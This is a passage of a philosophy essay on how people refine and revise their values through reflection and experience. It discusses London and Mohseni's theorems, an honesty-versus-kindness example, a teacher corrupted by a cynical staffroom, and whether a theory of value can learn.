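So she should think before she chooses. London and Mohseni prove that the gain is always positive under these assumptions, as long as thinking has no downside of its own. This is because the larger of two different numbers is always greater than their average.

If thinking takes time or effort, a person should keep refining as long as the next refinement is worth more than the time or effort it takes. If successive refinements bring gains of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the effort of each is equivalent to a loss of 0.3, she should refine twice.

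A second theorem concerns conflicts between values. Suppose a friend asks Ann what she thinks of his bad novel, and she scores her options separately for honesty and kindness.

| Option | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the subject | 3 | 6 |
| Tell him the truth | 8 | 3 |
| Tell him bluntly at dinner | 8 | −1 |
| Tell him in private and offer to help | 8 | 7 |

At first she sees only the top two rows, and can't choose between them without deciding how to weigh honesty against kindness. The last two rows are ways of doing what the second describes. Their kindness scores average 3, as she expected. But telling him in private is at least as good as every alternative on both scales and better than each on at least one, so she can choose it without setting any weights.

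By the theorem, refinement has some chance of revealing an option like this, provided that Ann's beliefs about what she might discover allow for one. That is not a strong result, because the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem doesn't specify how large the chance is, and London and Mohseni acknowledge that refinement may not resolve the conflict. If the private talk had scored only 4 for kindness, Ann would still have had to choose. Sartre's student could look for a way to serve the Free French close to home, but if there is none, he still has two incommensurable options.

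The result's practical advice is to look for better options before arguing about weights. London and Mohseni illustrate this with an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can get everything they want once they stop thinking only about how much of the orange each gets.

London and Mohseni's model covers people who work out more precisely what they already care about. They say it does not cover transformative experiences, so it fits Callard's decision in Hungary better than her years in Classics. They conclude that people should treat their utility functions as provisional hypotheses, which is close to Dewey's view. They also think their results favour pluralism, but the first theorem helps a hedonist just as much, since she too can discover that one kind of medicine would please her more.

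### When experience corrupts

Aristotle knew that experience can damage judgement. He said that pleasure and pain can ruin a person's beliefs about what to do, though they do not distort her belief about the angles of a triangle. Randell's example of a teacher shows how this might happen. She joins a school where her colleagues have given up on the pupils. After a few years she understands why, and begins to care more about being accepted in the staffroom than about teaching well. People who adopt a simple score as their own goal can change in a similar way. Callard sets such cases aside because she assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better.

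Asking whether the teacher approves of the change would not help, because she does, and so might the woman who no longer minds going without an education. Mill's test, which favours the judgement of people who have experienced both alternatives, does even worse. The jaded teacher has known both hope and cynicism, while her new colleague has known only hope, so the test would make the cynic the better judge.

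The first theorem doesn't help either, because its reflection assumption rules the problem out. Suppose someone now values helping pupils at 8 but expects that, on average, a year in the school would lower that value to 3. The assumption forbids this difference between her present value and the one she expects to have. She might decide that the later value is wiser and adopt it now, or that the year would corrupt her and she should stay away. The mathematics applies only after she has made that decision.

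Murdoch's example of the mother and Anderson's account of Mill suggest a better test: whether the later view can explain what was wrong with the earlier one. The mother could point to her jealousy. But the jaded teacher will say that she used to be naive and wanted to feel noble, while her young colleague will say that the older teacher is exhausted and wants to fit in. Each can explain the other's view as a mistake, so they can make progress only by checking facts, such as whether pupils who get extra help do better. If they do, the older teacher's cynicism rested partly on a false belief. This works because both women still think it matters whether the pupils do well. If the older one has stopped caring about that, the evidence will not move her, and an observer who says she has become worse is relying on their own judgement of what matters.

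### Whether a stated theory can learn

The claim that people learn values through experience is about how they find out what is good, so a formal theory could still describe what they find. Sailors learned the shape of coastlines by sailing along them, and printers could then put what they learned on a chart. Aristotle and McDowell think that what a wise person learns cannot be written down like this, but they need the separate argument about rules to show it. London and Mohseni's own model includes an ideal agent who has considered every possible refinement and has a complete utility function.

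If Paul's argument works, it creates a problem for using a theory of value to guide choices. Hedonists can still say there is a fact about how pleasant Ann's life as a parent would be, even if she can't know it. Desire theorists have a deeper problem, because parenthood may change Ann's desires, and they have to say whether her life goes well by her present desires or her later ones. They could add a rule for this and keep the theory exact, but they would have to defend the rule separately.

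A theory can also change while being exact at every stage. Someone might list pleasure and knowledge as the only goods, then add friendship after her first close friendship, and both lists could include precise weights. The arguments from experience count against a theorist who says that her list is final, or that a person could apply it well without experience of life, but not against one who treats it as her best statement so far. Mill, who replaced Bentham's hedonism with his own, is a good example of the latter.

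But the theorist who revised her list added friendship for reasons that the old list did not contain. She could add a rule for revision, such as "adopt whatever nearly everyone who knows both ways of living prefers", which is roughly Mill's test. That would make the whole procedure mechanical if someone could say exactly who counts as knowing both, but the example of the jaded teacher shows how hard that is. Nobody has proved that an exact rule is impossible, but for now people who revise their theories from experience also need judgement to decide whose experience to trust.
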